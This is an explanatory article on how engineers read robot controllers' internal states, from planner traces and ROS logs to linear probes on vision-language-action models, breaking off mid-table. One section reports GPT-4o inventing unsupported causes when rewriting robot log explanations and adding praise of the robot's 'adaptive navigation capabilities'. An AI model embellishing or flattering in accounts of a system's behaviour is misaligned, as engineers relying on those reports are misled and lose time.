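# Reading a robot's internal states to explain its behaviour to engineers

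## What a robot's internal states are and why engineers read them

A robot's internal states are everything its controller holds or computes between sensor input and motor command. These may include estimates of where objects are, a selected goal, the results of rule checks and a planned path, or long lists of numbers passed through the layers of a neural network. When a robot does something unexpected, engineers can record these states and try to work out from them what went wrong. In robots whose programmers wrote each step by hand, the states have names and an engineer can often print them. In robots that run on large neural networks, the states are unlabelled numbers, and most of the research on reading them dates from 2025 and 2026.

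Suppose an engineer instructs a robot arm to put a can of soup in a basket. The arm grasps the can, carries it across the table and sets it down beside the basket. A video of the attempt is compatible with at least four causes:

- The controller misjudged where the basket stands.
- It located the basket correctly but pursued another goal, such as clearing the can to one side.
- It replayed a movement learned in training, which ended where the basket used to stand.
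- It computed the right movement and the motor control failed: a joint stopped short, or the gripper opened too early.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a worse version of this fault. The researchers tested a policy, the part of a robot's software that maps observations, and often an instruction, to actions. It put alphabet soup in a basket when told to, but when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, it put the soup on the floor. Their experiments suggest that the policy was replaying a movement, but they needed evidence from inside the network to argue for this.

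### One decision in a hand-built controller

In a controller that programmers wrote themselves, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects with coordinates, including the can and the basket. A planner stores the goal "soup in basket" and a set of actions with preconditions. The gripper must be empty before it can grasp the can, and must be holding the can before it can place it. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain themselves, describes the simplest scheme as one in which the robot chains together actions whose preconditions hold. The same preconditions are later used to answer "how?" and "why?". In one of the review's examples, a robot has to pick up a trolley. It must first detect the trolley and drive up to it. It then either lifts the trolley itself or, if space is too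 tight, asks a person to load it.

Once the planner selects "place", a motion planner computes a path of joint angles that ends over the basket. A low-level controller then drives the motors along the path and measures how far each joint lags behind its command.

Each stage produces data an engineer can record: the estimated position of the basket, the active goal, the preconditions evaluated as true, the planned path, and the gap between commanded and measured joint angles. For the soup, the engineer checks these in order. If the estimated basket position is five centimetres off, perception is at fault. If the position is right but the active goal is wrong, the fault is in goal selection. If the path ends in the basket but the joints stopped short, the motors or their control failed. Planner displays and logs make these checks routine. Grant and colleagues note that traditional robotics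 allows this by construction, since engineers can directly inspect the kinematics (the geometry that links joint angles to the position of the hand) and the control model.

### The same decision in a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers usually build one on a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into a perception module, a "brain" that fuses the inputs, and an action module. These modules only loosely resemble the hand-built pipeline, because a VLA need not have any variable that holds the basket's position.

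A simple example is OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters. It has a visual encoder, a projector and a language model (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The encoder divides the camera image into patches, and each of its two vision networks computes a vector of numbers for every patch, producing 256 vectors per network (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The projector converts these vectors into the language model's input format. The words of the instruction enter in the same format, so image patches and words form one sequence of tokens, the units a language model works on.

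The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that process this sequence one after another. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads it, draws in information from other positions, and adds its own result. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. After the last layer, OpenVLA outputs a command of seven numbers, which give the change in the hand's position and orientation and the state of the gripper. It outputs these numbers as if they were words. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that each number falls into one of 256 bins, which replace the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary.

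Many later models keep the pretrained vision-language model as a backbone and add an action expert, a separate module that generates movement from what the backbone has computed. In the *π0* (2024) model, the expert has 300 million of the 3.3 billion parameters. It predicts an action chunk, which here is 50 future movements produced at once, with one token for each movement. It turns random noise into a chunk over several passes, a method known as flow matching. In the *π*0.6* (2025) model, the expert has 860 million parameters and can draw on activations throughout the rest of the network. It outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times per second. The model also writes a short text naming the current sub-task, at a slower rate than it moves, which gives engineers one intermediate state already in words.

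The models form the movement in different places, so where an engineer would look for it depends on the model. Most of the figures below come from Grant and colleagues' descriptions of the versions they studied.

| Model | Parameters | Where it computes the movement | Movements per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | In the language model, as action tokens | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | In the language model, with a small output network | 8 |
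| π0.5 | 3 billion | In an 18-layer action expert | 50 |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | In a 32-layer action expert | 50 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | In a 16-layer diffusion transformer | 16 |

In the soup example, an engineer with a VLA could record the vectors for the image patches, the residual stream at the image, instruction and action positions after any layer, the successive drafts of the action chunk, the final command, and the joint readings that show whether the arm moved as commanded. The final command and joint readings are as easy to read as they were in the hand-built controller, so a motor failure is still easy to recognise. The other recordings are hard to interpret because they contain so many numbers, none of them with a label such as "basket". The action expert of π0.5, for example, carries 1,024 numbers at each of 50 action positions through 18 layers, or nearly a million numbers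 for each of the ten passes that produce one chunk.

### What LIBERO measures

Most experiments on reading VLAs run in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark to study how robots transfer knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones, but interpretability researchers mostly just take a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO, let it attempt each task many times, and count the successes. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the simulator marks it as a success or a failure by a fixed rule.

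The version of LIBERO that Grant and colleagues use has four suites of ten tasks. One varies the goal within a shared scene, one varies the object to pick up, one varies spatial relations, and the fourth mixes all of these. Fine-tuned VLAs succeed in over 90% of rollouts, but that success may not carry over to changed layouts. Grant and colleagues cite a robustness benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which small shifts in object positions reduced success to 0% for OpenVLA and π0 on every LIBERO task and to at most 38% for π0.5. A policy could therefore score highly on LIBERO either by locating the basket or by memorising where it stands. The simulator holds the true position of every object, so researchers can use it to check a position decoded from a policy's internal states, whereas on a real robot somebody has to measure the true position.

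### What engineers need that users do not

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adopts a list of four reasons people want explanations of machines: to justify behaviour, to control and correct a system by locating its flaws, to improve it, and to learn what it has learned. A user mostly needs the justification. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people were most satisfied by explanations that gave a purpose. For example, the owner of a kitchen might well be satisfied with "The arm was putting the soup away."

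It is nearly useless to the person who has to repair the arm. An engineer needs to know where the fault is, because the four possible causes call for different work: recalibrating the camera, correcting how the policy uses instructions, collecting demonstrations with the basket in other places, or servicing a joint. The engineer also needs to know when the fault returns, such as whether the arm misses whenever the basket moves, only when it moves left, or only with this can. Without those conditions, nobody can reproduce the failure or confirm that it is fixed. The explanation also has to suggest what to change, which a true statement about the robot may easily not do.

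Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues observe that the most reliable account of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest account to follow may be a simplification that misleads. A user can tolerate some simplification, but an engineer who retrains a policy based on a wrong explanation loses time without fixing the fault.

### Explanations from behaviour alone

Engineers can also explain a robot's behaviour without reading its internal states. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full one well-developed method, intention-aware policy graphs. An analyst watches an agent many times and describes each moment with a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice facts, such as what the agent is holding. The analyst then uses counts of these observations to calculate the probability of each action in each state, and of each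 next state after each action. These probabilities form a graph, with states as nodes and actions on the edges.

The analyst next proposes a "desire": a set of states together with an action that would fulfil the desire there. For the soup, the states would be those in which the gripper holds the can over the basket, and the action would be to open the gripper. The agent's "intention" $I_d(s)$ towards desire $d$ in state $s$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire from there:

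$$I_d(s) = \sum_{q} P(q)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } q)$$

Here $q$ runs over every sequence of states and actions that leads from $s$ to a state where the desire can be fulfilled, and $a_d$ is the action that fulfils it. The analyst also sets a commitment threshold and ignores any intention below it. Raising the threshold makes the remaining explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

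Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup, with graphs built from 1,500 episodes. In one state, an agent stands at a finished pot with a dish in its hands, but its intention to serve is only 0.505, just over the threshold of 0.5. They analysed the graph further and found that the other agent was standing near the plates and often took one, after which the first agent frequently gave up serving and left it to its partner. This finding helps engineers understand when a behaviour breaks down, and it required no access to either agent's network.

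The approach works on any observable system, and every number in its answers comes from counted events. But "intention" here means a forecast, which need not correspond to anything inside the agent. The graph also depends on which facts the analyst recorded. Montese and colleagues built one from 830 driving trajectories, but the dataset's maps do not give the colour of traffic lights, so they had to treat every light as red when asking whether the car meant to stop. Analysts also cannot use the method to reason about a course of action that nobody observed.

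In the soup example, a policy that misjudges the basket's position and a policy that replays a memorised path may move the arm identically, in which case they produce the same graph. With enough rollouts and the right facts recorded, an engineer could learn from the graph that the arm misses when the basket stands further left, but not which computation to repair. Engineers who have access to the controller therefore have good reason to use both observed behaviour, to find the conditions under which the fault occurs, and internal states, to locate the fault within the controller.

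### Recording, translating, testing

Reading internal states takes three steps. The first is to record a state while the robot runs. In a hand-built controller, engineers write variables to a log. In a neural policy, they attach a hook, a piece of code that copies or overwrites a layer's output. The right place for the hook depends on the model. Grant and colleagues hooked the full output of each layer in most of their models, but SmolVLA bypasses the standard layer wrapper when it runs, so a hook there would not have altered anything the policy used. They attached it further in. Storage is also a practical limit, as their activation recordings took up 4.3 terabytes.

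The second step translates the record into a named fact, sentence, picture or timeline that a person can read. Planner states need little translation. To translate activations, researchers train further models. The simplest is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts a named fact, such as the basket's position, from the activations.

A successful translation does not show that the state affected the robot's behaviour. Grant and colleagues could tell from late-layer activations, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of instruction a policy had received, even where the instruction made little difference to its movements. The third step therefore tests whether the state caused the behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes the strongest interpretability work as identifying the causal mechanism behind an output, rather than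 stopping at a qualitative impression. Marfil and colleagues organise their review around Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causal knowledge, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are seeing, doing and imagining. Reading a state with a probe belongs on the lowest rung. To reach the next, the engineer has to change the state and watch what the robot does.

One common way is activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses it inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to find where changes in wording take effect. In the soup example, an engineer who has decoded the basket's position from a layer would overwrite that layer with activations recorded when the basket was somewhere else. If the arm then heads for that other place, the layer helps to direct the movement. If the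 arm moves as before, the policy probably wasn't using the decoded position to direct it, at least not through that layer.

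## Explaining robots that decide with explicit goals, plans and rules

When programmers have named a controller's goals, plans and rules, its states are easy to record and translate. A tool copies out the names as the controller uses them, and a lookup table turns many of them into words. Choosing which events to report is harder, because some of these controllers produce thousands of events a minute and an engineer needs only the few relevant to the fault.

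Much of this work predates large neural policies. Researchers built prototypes of a live display for reactive planners, a question-answering tool for software agents, and motion planners that return reasons along with paths. Engineers today mostly work with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework for robot software that comes with log messages and viewers. Research from 2025 and 2026 adds language models that read the logs.

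### Reactive planners

A reactive planner runs through a stored plan many times a second and carries out whichever part fits the current sensor readings, rather than working out a sequence of actions in advance. POSH (Parallel-rooted, Ordered Slip-stack Hierarchical) is one family of such planners. *ABOD3* (Theodorou, 2017) describes POSH plans as layered, with a collection of drives at the top. Each drive pursues one behaviour and has a sensor condition that triggers it. Only one drive can be active per cycle, and the planner selects it by priority. Below the drives are competences, which are sets of steps with their own priorities and conditions, and action patterns, which are fixed sequences of actions.

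Instinct is a later planner of this kind, designed for low-power processors and with added features for debugging a plan while it runs (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, *Instinct*). As the robot moves, Instinct sends out a "transparency feed", a real-time trace of its processing and state. The planner identifies plan elements by number, and its C++ library (Wortham, *Instinct Planner*, 2016) has a class that stores readable names for those numbers.

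ABOD3 displays the feed. It receives the trace over a network connection and draws the plan as a diagram. A plan element flashes when the planner calls it, glows more brightly the more often the planner has called it recently, and dims over an interval that the user sets. The glow summarises a trace that nobody could read line by line. An agent with a POSH plan may call plan elements thousands of times a minute, according to Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*. ABOD3 can also play a recorded feed alongside a video of the robot, using the feed's time stamps to synchronise them.

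Suppose a robot keeps turning on the spot in an empty room. Its plan contains a drive for avoiding obstacles and a lower-priority drive for exploring. The robot receives a stream of distance readings, and its trace is a long run of calls to "avoid obstacle". On the display, that element glows steadily while "explore" stays dim. The engineer selects the glowing element and follows the trace back to the sensor reading that triggered it. Theodorou and colleagues thought developers should be able to work this way. If the sensor reading is ten centimetres, the distance sensor is at fault, because the room is empty.

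ABOD3 shows which element ran, but the engineer has to draw the conclusion. In 2017 it lacked breakpoints and a way to fast-forward through recordings, which Theodorou planned to add. For places where a screen is impractical, Wortham and Rogers had the robot say its choice of behaviour aloud in *The Muttering Robot*. Theodorou and colleagues doubted that anyone could follow so many events by ear alone.

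### Agents with beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention agent keeps a store of beliefs about the world, a set of long-term goals (its desires), and a set of intentions, which are the goals it is actively pursuing together with partly completed plans for reaching them. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built an explanation tool for agents in Gwendolen, a programming language of this type. A Gwendolen plan has the form

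$$e : \{g\} \leftarrow ds$$

The plan applies when an event $e$ has occurred, such as the agent adopting a goal, and the agent's beliefs and goals satisfy the guard $g$. The agent then works through the steps $ds$, which may be actions, changes of belief or further goals.

With an ordinary debugger, a programmer sets a breakpoint and runs the program forwards from there. A "why" question requires going backwards. Koeman and colleagues therefore record what they call an omniscient trace, which lets a programmer return to any past moment of the run. Saving the agent's full state at every step would slow the program down, so the tool saves only key events and rebuilds the state from them. It records when the agent:

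- creates, selects or modifies an intention;
- finds that the guard of a plan holds;
- lists the plans that apply and selects one;
- carries out an action;
- gains or loses a belief or a goal.

The trace is still long. Koeman and colleagues print a sample from a robot that has to pick up rubble, in which adopting the single goal "the robot is holding rubble" takes up most of seven entries.

To answer a question, the tool walks back through the trace by fixed rules. In simplified notation, the rule for an action $a$ that the agent carried out at step $N$ is

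$$\text{why}(\text{act}(a, i_k)_N) = \text{select}(p, i_k)_{N'} \;\text{ because }\; \text{why}(\text{select}(p, i_k)_{N'}), \qquad a \in p$$

Here $p$ is the plan that contains the action, and $N'$ is the most recent earlier step at which the agent selected that plan. The label $k$ identifies the intention. It is needed because an agent may switch between several intentions, so the event just before an action in the trace may be unrelated to it.

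For the robot that lifts rubble, the input is what the robot perceives, including its own position. The recorded trace contains the events listed above. If a user asks why the robot performed the action `lift_rubble`, the tool finds the plan that contained the action and explains that the agent selected this plan because its guard was true and the event it responds to had occurred. The explanation stops there by default, but the user can click on the belief `at(5, 5)` to ask why the agent held it. The rules then lead back to when the agent started to add the belief, and from there to a perception or to the program's initial beliefs, where the chain ends.

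The result is still a string of logical symbols, so the programmer supplies a predicate dictionary. For example, it maps `state(X)` to "the robot is in state X". A separate built-in translation turns `+!` into "added the goal". Koeman and colleagues wrote such a dictionary for an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs and must choose a route between a rig's legs based on wind and risk. Its developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to operators, but nobody had formally evaluated the tool.

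The tool also shortens its answers in ways that suit users better than engineers. Koeman and colleagues left out that the earlier steps of a plan had succeeded, because they thought users would not count this as part of an explanation, but an engineer may need that information. They also postponed "why not?" questions. In the soup can example from the previous section, an engineer would probably ask why the gripper did not open over the basket, and the prototype could not have answered.

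A chat interface called MIRIAM answers both kinds of question, but its answers are based on an expert's explanations. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes the interface, which was built for vehicles that work far from their operators, such as deep under water. An expert watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned these comments into a decision tree. When an operator asks why the vehicle is surfacing, the software compares the tree with the mission's current status and history, finds the possible reasons and gives each a probability. Templates then turn the reasons into sentences, worded differently for probabilities above 80%, from 40% to 80%, and below 40%. If the operator asks why the vehicle is not taking a GPS fix, the reply gives the constraints that prevent it.

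Chiyah Garcia and colleagues point out that this method works with any controller, including a neural network, because it never reads the controller's code. Not reading the code is a serious weakness for an engineer, because the tree contains an expert's understanding of how the vehicle is meant to decide. If a programming error makes the vehicle surface for some other reason, MIRIAM will still give the expert's reasons.

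### Motion planners

A motion planner usually returns either a path or a notice of failure, without a reason for either. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, presents two prototypes that answer "why did you fail?" and "why this path and not that one?".

These tools take a planning problem as input, which is to find the path $\xi$ with the lowest cost $C[\xi]$ that satisfies a set of constraints $H$. The constraints may require the hand to end at a target, forbid collisions or limit speed. The tools need to record little of the search because they produce explanations by changing the problem and solving it again. They keep the problem, the settings and the result.

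After a failure, the tool tries every subset $H_i$ of the constraints. Where it drops the requirement to reach the target, it adds a penalty for the distance by which the hand misses. Among the solutions that avoid collisions, it picks the one with the lowest value of

$$C[\xi_i] - \beta\,|H_i| + \gamma\, C_{\text{target}}[\xi_i]$$

The positive weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ favour solutions that keep many constraints and end close to the target. In one experiment, a simulated Toyota robot had to grasp a water tap, and the planner failed. The tool's output showed that the problem would be feasible if the speed limit were removed and the target moved 0.15 metres. An engineer can then move the robot's base or relax the limit. The search grows quickly, though, because three constraints have eight subsets and ten have 1,024.

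A planner can also fail on a problem that has a solution. The optimiser in the prototype improves a rough starting path, normally a straight line between start and goal. When the task was to move an arm from above a table to below it, the optimiser failed from the straight line. The tool tried random starting paths until one worked, and gave the original starting path as the cause of the failure. Three of the roboticists who reviewed this explanation said the planner should have tried several starting paths anyway. If every attempt fails, the tool can only report that the problem is infeasible or hard, because it cannot distinguish between the two.

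For "why this path and not that one?", the user draws the expected path $\xi_B$ by setting a few waypoints. A hand-drawn path often breaks a constraint, so the tool looks for a feasible path close to it:

$$\xi_C = \arg\min_{\xi}\; C[\xi] + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \xi(t) - \xi_B(t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } H$$

It then compares the cost of $\xi_C$ with that of the planner's own path $\xi_A$. In one test, the robot reached for a handle, and a hypothetical user asked why it did not approach from the front. The user's path would have hit an object behind the robot, so the tool found a nearby path without the collision. It reported that the planner's path had a lower cost, measured as the sum of squared velocities. If the user's alternative had not had a higher cost, the tool would have reported that the planner needed a starting path closer to that alternative, which indicates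 to an engineer that the planner has a weakness.

The other prototype uses a planner that keeps improving its path until time runs out. It had ten seconds to plan a path to a shelf, and it did not choose the route to the left of a table that the user expected. When Brandão and colleagues reran it with a longer limit, it found a path close to the expected one after about thirty seconds, so the explanation was the ten-second limit.

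These answers are stronger evidence than a trace because removing the speed limit and solving again is an intervention, on the second rung of the ladder of causal knowledge, whereas a trace only lists what happened. But the tool reports only one change that would have helped, and the weights determine which one. Other changes may work equally well, and one reviewer asked whether users should see all of them. The tool also doesn't check the planner's map. If the robot has stored the basket's position five centimetres off, the tool will correctly explain why the planner chose its path but won't show that the path leads to the wrong place.

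### Log messages in ROS

*Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) calls ROS the de facto standard for robotic systems. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) cites an estimate that 55% of commercial robots shipped in 2024, more than 915,000 units, contained at least one ROS package. A ROS system consists of programs called nodes, which exchange messages over named channels called topics. Nodes send their text logs to the topic `/rosout`, and engineers can record these logs in files called rosbags.

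Engineers usually debug robots with tools made for ROS. The command `ros2 doctor` checks the health of the system, the rqt tools plot data and show how nodes connect, and rviz draws sensor data in three dimensions. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana describe these tools as powerful for experienced users but mostly retrospective. Engineers still have to work out the explanation from the data themselves.

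Early attempts to automate that step used fixed rules. Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes a system that could answer two questions. To explain a change of path, it checked whether the distance to the goal had risen above a threshold and whether an obstacle was near. If both were true, it printed a ready-made sentence that blamed the obstacle. Later systems gave a language model either the log in pieces or only the entries most similar to the user's question.

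Scheltinga instead trained a language model on logs. The logs came from a simulated TIAGo robot that had to visit a series of waypoints, sometimes with obstacles missing from its map or a waypoint outside the map. Standard log messages were not detailed enough, so Scheltinga added custom ones. The 75 recordings yielded 900 questions with answers, which GPT-4o wrote and Scheltinga checked by hand. Scheltinga used these to train a smaller model, Mistral 7B. GPT-4o then rewrote Mistral's answers for experts or non-experts at three lengths.

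*ROS Help Desk* gives the language model more information. One node monitors the log for exceptions and fatal errors. Another checks the camera and the lidar, a laser distance scanner, for missing frames, blank images or invalid readings, because some errors never appear in the log. The language model receives alerts from both nodes, runs diagnostic tools, reads source code if necessary, and writes a report.

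Language models also have to identify how the parts of a robot's software connect. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, they answered about 98% of questions about ROS systems correctly. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 concerned whether two particular nodes exchange messages. These errors matter because an engineer tracing a fault from the camera to the motors needs to know which node sends data to which.

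### From six log entries to two sentences

One of Scheltinga's runs shows how much an explanation leaves out. Someone asked whether the robot had met any obstacles, and the trained model's reply quoted nine log entries. Three repeat earlier entries exactly or nearly, and the other six are below. A costmap is the grid on which the robot marks where it can and cannot drive.

| Log entry | What happens to it in the explanation |
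|---|---|
| New obstacle detected at position (1.5, -3.5) | Kept |
| Failed to get a plan. | Merged into "could not find a usable path" |
| Robot is nearing the obstacle. Path is being replanned. | Reduced to "several attempts" |
| TebLocalPlannerROS: trajectory is not feasible. Resetting planner... | Merged with the planning failure; planner's name dropped |
| Clearing both costmaps outside a square (3.00m) large centered on the robot. | Dropped |
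| Failed to reach waypoint 1 | Kept |

A careful explanation would be, "The robot did not reach waypoint 1. After it detected a new obstacle at (1.5, −3.5), it could not find a usable path in several attempts."

This summary is enough to decide where to look, but an engineer would soon want the details it leaves out. It does not distinguish between getting no plan and having a local planner reject a trajectory, which are different failures and may require changes to different settings. It omits that the robot cleared its costmaps, so an engineer might suggest discarding old obstacle markings when the robot had already tried that. It also omits that the robot went on to reach waypoints 2 and 3.

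The word "after" is deliberate, because the log gives the order of events but does not establish that the obstacle caused the failure, even if that is likely. An engineer could test this by removing the obstacle in simulation and running the task again. The trained model went beyond the log by writing that the obstacle "led to" the failure. In its version for experts, GPT-4o wrote that the obstacle triggered the replanning, and ended by praising the robot's "adaptive navigation capabilities".

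### Where these explanations break down

A trace contains only what a programmer thought to name. If nobody wrote a log message for a slipping gripper, the log will look the same whether the robot drops a can or places it successfully. Scheltinga's custom messages and the sensor checks in *ROS Help Desk* are meant to fill such gaps, but they cover only faults that somebody foresaw.

Even when the system notices a fault, it may not find the cause. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana introduced seven kinds of fault into a simulated robot, such as delayed camera images, corrupted lidar data and a crashed node. *ROS Help Desk* detected all of them. Across five reports on each fault, it identified the type of error 89% of the time but the true cause only 18% of the time, and it never found the cause of the camera faults. The researchers did not treat the 18% figure as a main result, because the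 cause was a node they had added to tamper with messages, which no real robot would contain. Another language model also judged whether the cause was correct. The gap is still large, and the system usually described a symptom without giving the information an engineer needs for a repair.

Language models may fill this gap with guesses. In another of Scheltinga's examples, the robot failed to find a path to its third waypoint. The trained model reported the failure and the robot's attempts to recover. GPT-4o's rewritten version added that the problem might lie in the costmap settings or in obstacles that the robot had not accounted for. Neither suggestion came from the original answer, and the question was only which waypoints the robot had received. An engineer who followed these suggestions could waste time on the costmap settings. Yet a panel of three language models, including GPT-4o itself,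 rated the medium-length expert versions that GPT-4o had written slightly higher for accuracy than the originals, at 6.75 against 6.51 out of 7.

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, warn that large language models often lack knowledge of a robot's internal states and produce fluent text without a basis in fact. They therefore use logic to establish the facts and the language model only to word them. They recorded a robot and a person inspecting cases for solid-state drives together. For each run, the software computes the cost, the duration and the number of tasks. For each of these measures, it then finds the shortest range of values that covers a chosen share of past runs, and it calls a run typical if all three values fall within their ranges. The results go into an ontology, a database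 of facts with formal rules for reasoning about them. A separate program retrieves the facts that distinguish two runs, and the language model rewrites them in shorter and clearer sentences. This gives the model less opportunity to invent causes, but the facts are only comparisons, so an engineer who learns that a run took unusually long still has to find out why.

*Skeptic* (2026) addresses the problem through the format of its log. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and revises robot programs, receives an event log built from the robot's commands, joint readings and depth images. The log keeps each observed change separate from the physical explanation proposed for it. When a gripper closes on nothing, for instance, the log records the diagnosis "empty closure" separately from the robot readings and depth observations that support it. If the diagnosis looks doubtful,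 the agent can go back to those measurements. The same format would suit a human engineer, who could reject an explanation without distrusting the whole log.

None of these methods can show what happens inside a neural network that handles perception. *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* (Weber and Wermter, 2020) describes robots that represent goals and beliefs as symbols but use neural networks to recognise objects. Such a robot can state its goals and beliefs because they are already symbols, but its object recognition is harder to explain. If the paper's humanoid robot, NICO, grasps the wrong object, it may have misunderstood the command or misidentified the object. NICO can report which words of the command it treated as important, which a person can understand. The equivalent for vision is a map of the pixels that influenced the decision, which may not show why the network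 mistook one object for another.

The same limit applies to the soup can example. A wrong basket position in the trace suggests a perception error, but the trace records only the detector's output, not how its neural network computed it. A vision-language-action model makes the whole decision inside such a network, so an engineer who wants to check a basket position has to extract one from the activations.

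## Decoding a neural policy's activations into named facts

The usual tool for this is a linear probe. To train one, engineers run the policy in a simulator and save a pair at every time step: the activation $h$ of one layer, and a label $y$ that the simulator supplies. The label is 1 if the fact is true at that moment and 0 if it is false. For the soup can, the fact might be "the gripper is holding the can". The probe estimates the probability that the fact is true:

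$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds the products to a constant $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to convert the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to match these values to the labels as closely as possible, without changing the policy. For a quantity such as the basket's position, engineers leave out $\sigma$ and fit an ordinary regression. They usually score it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

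They then test the probe on rollouts they did not use to fit it. Holding out single frames isn't enough, because a robot barely moves from one frame to the next, so almost every test frame would have a near-copy in the training data.

Probes are deliberately simple because a large network might itself work out the basket's position from raw image information in $h$. Its success would then show little more than that the basket was in the camera's view. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the position, the policy's own layers have probably done most of the computation.

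### Reading 236 facts from OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained such probes on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the LIBERO suite that varies spatial relations. In all ten of the suite's tasks, the robot must pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The tasks differ in where that bowl is, for example next to a ramekin or in the top drawer of a cabinet. The researchers ran the policy until it had succeeded five times on each task and recorded those 50 episodes.

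OpenVLA's language model produces 33 hidden states at each time step, one from the input embedding and one from each of its 32 layers. Lu and colleagues recorded each as a vector of 4,096 numbers. They do not say which token position they used, or whether they averaged over several.

The labels came from detector functions that checked the simulator. The 224 object facts covered relations such as `on`, `inside`, `left-of` and `behind` for every suitable pair of objects, and properties such as whether a drawer is open. Another 12 action facts covered whether the robot has grasped a particular object and which object it should be moving towards. For each hidden state, the researchers trained one probe on the object facts and another on the action facts, 66 in total. Each probe has separate weights for every fact, so it can mark any combination of them as true.

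Many of these facts rarely changed, because only the two bowls start in different places from task to task. Lu and colleagues therefore removed every fact that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. This removed all the `on-table` facts and the fact that the stove was turned on. They also assigned each whole episode to either training or testing.

The probes' average accuracy for each kind of fact exceeded 0.90 in most layers. The probes on hidden state 0, the input embedding, did significantly worse for every kind of fact. The researchers had expected object facts to be easiest to read in early layers and action facts in later layers, where the network has combined the image with the instruction, but they found no such order. They suspected that their data may have hidden a difference between layers, because the scenes varied so little that the probes could score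 well in almost any layer.

### From probe outputs to a timeline

Lu and colleagues connected the probes to DIARC, a cognitive architecture that reasons with explicit symbols, like the belief-desire-intention agents of the previous section. The user picks a command in DIARC, which sends it to OpenVLA. At each time step, the software copies the activations from the layers that gave the best object probe and the best action probe. The probes turn these into a list of zeros and ones. A 1 for "bowl 1 is grasped" becomes the entry `grasped(bowl_1)` in DIARC's belief store.

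The same facts appear on a screen beside the live camera image. A fact turns green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false. Once the task is over, the engineer can drag a slider back to any time step and see the image and the facts together. For the task of moving the bowl that stands between the plate and the ramekin, the main changes are:

| Moment | Facts |
|---|---|
| The robot starts | `on-table(bowl_1)` and `should-move-towards(bowl_1)` are true |
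| The gripper closes on the bowl | `grasped(bowl_1)` becomes true |
| The arm lifts the bowl | `on-table(bowl_1)` becomes false; `should-move-towards(plate_1)` is true |
| The bowl is on the plate | `on(bowl_1, plate_1)` becomes true; `should-move-towards(plate_1)` is false |

These are the detectors' labels, which the probes have to reproduce from activations alone. A timeline from the trained probes would lack the `on-table` entries because Lu and colleagues dropped that relation.

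The timeline's entries can mean something different from those in a planner's trace, although the two look much alike. `should-move-towards` comes from the programmers' definition of the task. If the robot heads for the wrong bowl, the correct label is still the right bowl, so an accurate probe will show the engineer what the robot ought to be doing. In successful episodes, this is also what the robot is about to do.

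DIARC could detect contradictions in the decoded facts, such as a bowl that is both on a plate and inside a drawer. A contradiction would alert an engineer to a problem, though the error could be in the policy or the probe. Lu and colleagues left intervention by DIARC to later work. Others have since used linear probes to monitor π0.5 as it runs (*Progress Probes $P^2$*, 2026) and to correct a policy's behaviour during a task.

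### What 90% accuracy is worth

A fact such as `on(bowl_1, plate_1)` could easily be true in only 5% of frames, because it becomes true only at the end of an episode. A probe that always answers "no" would then be right 95% of the time but give the engineer no information. The table compares this probe with a more useful one on 1,000 invented frames, with the fact true in 50 of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on frames where the fact is true and its accuracy on frames where it is false.

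| | Always "no" | Useful probe |
|---|---|---|
| True frames found, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 0 | 60 |
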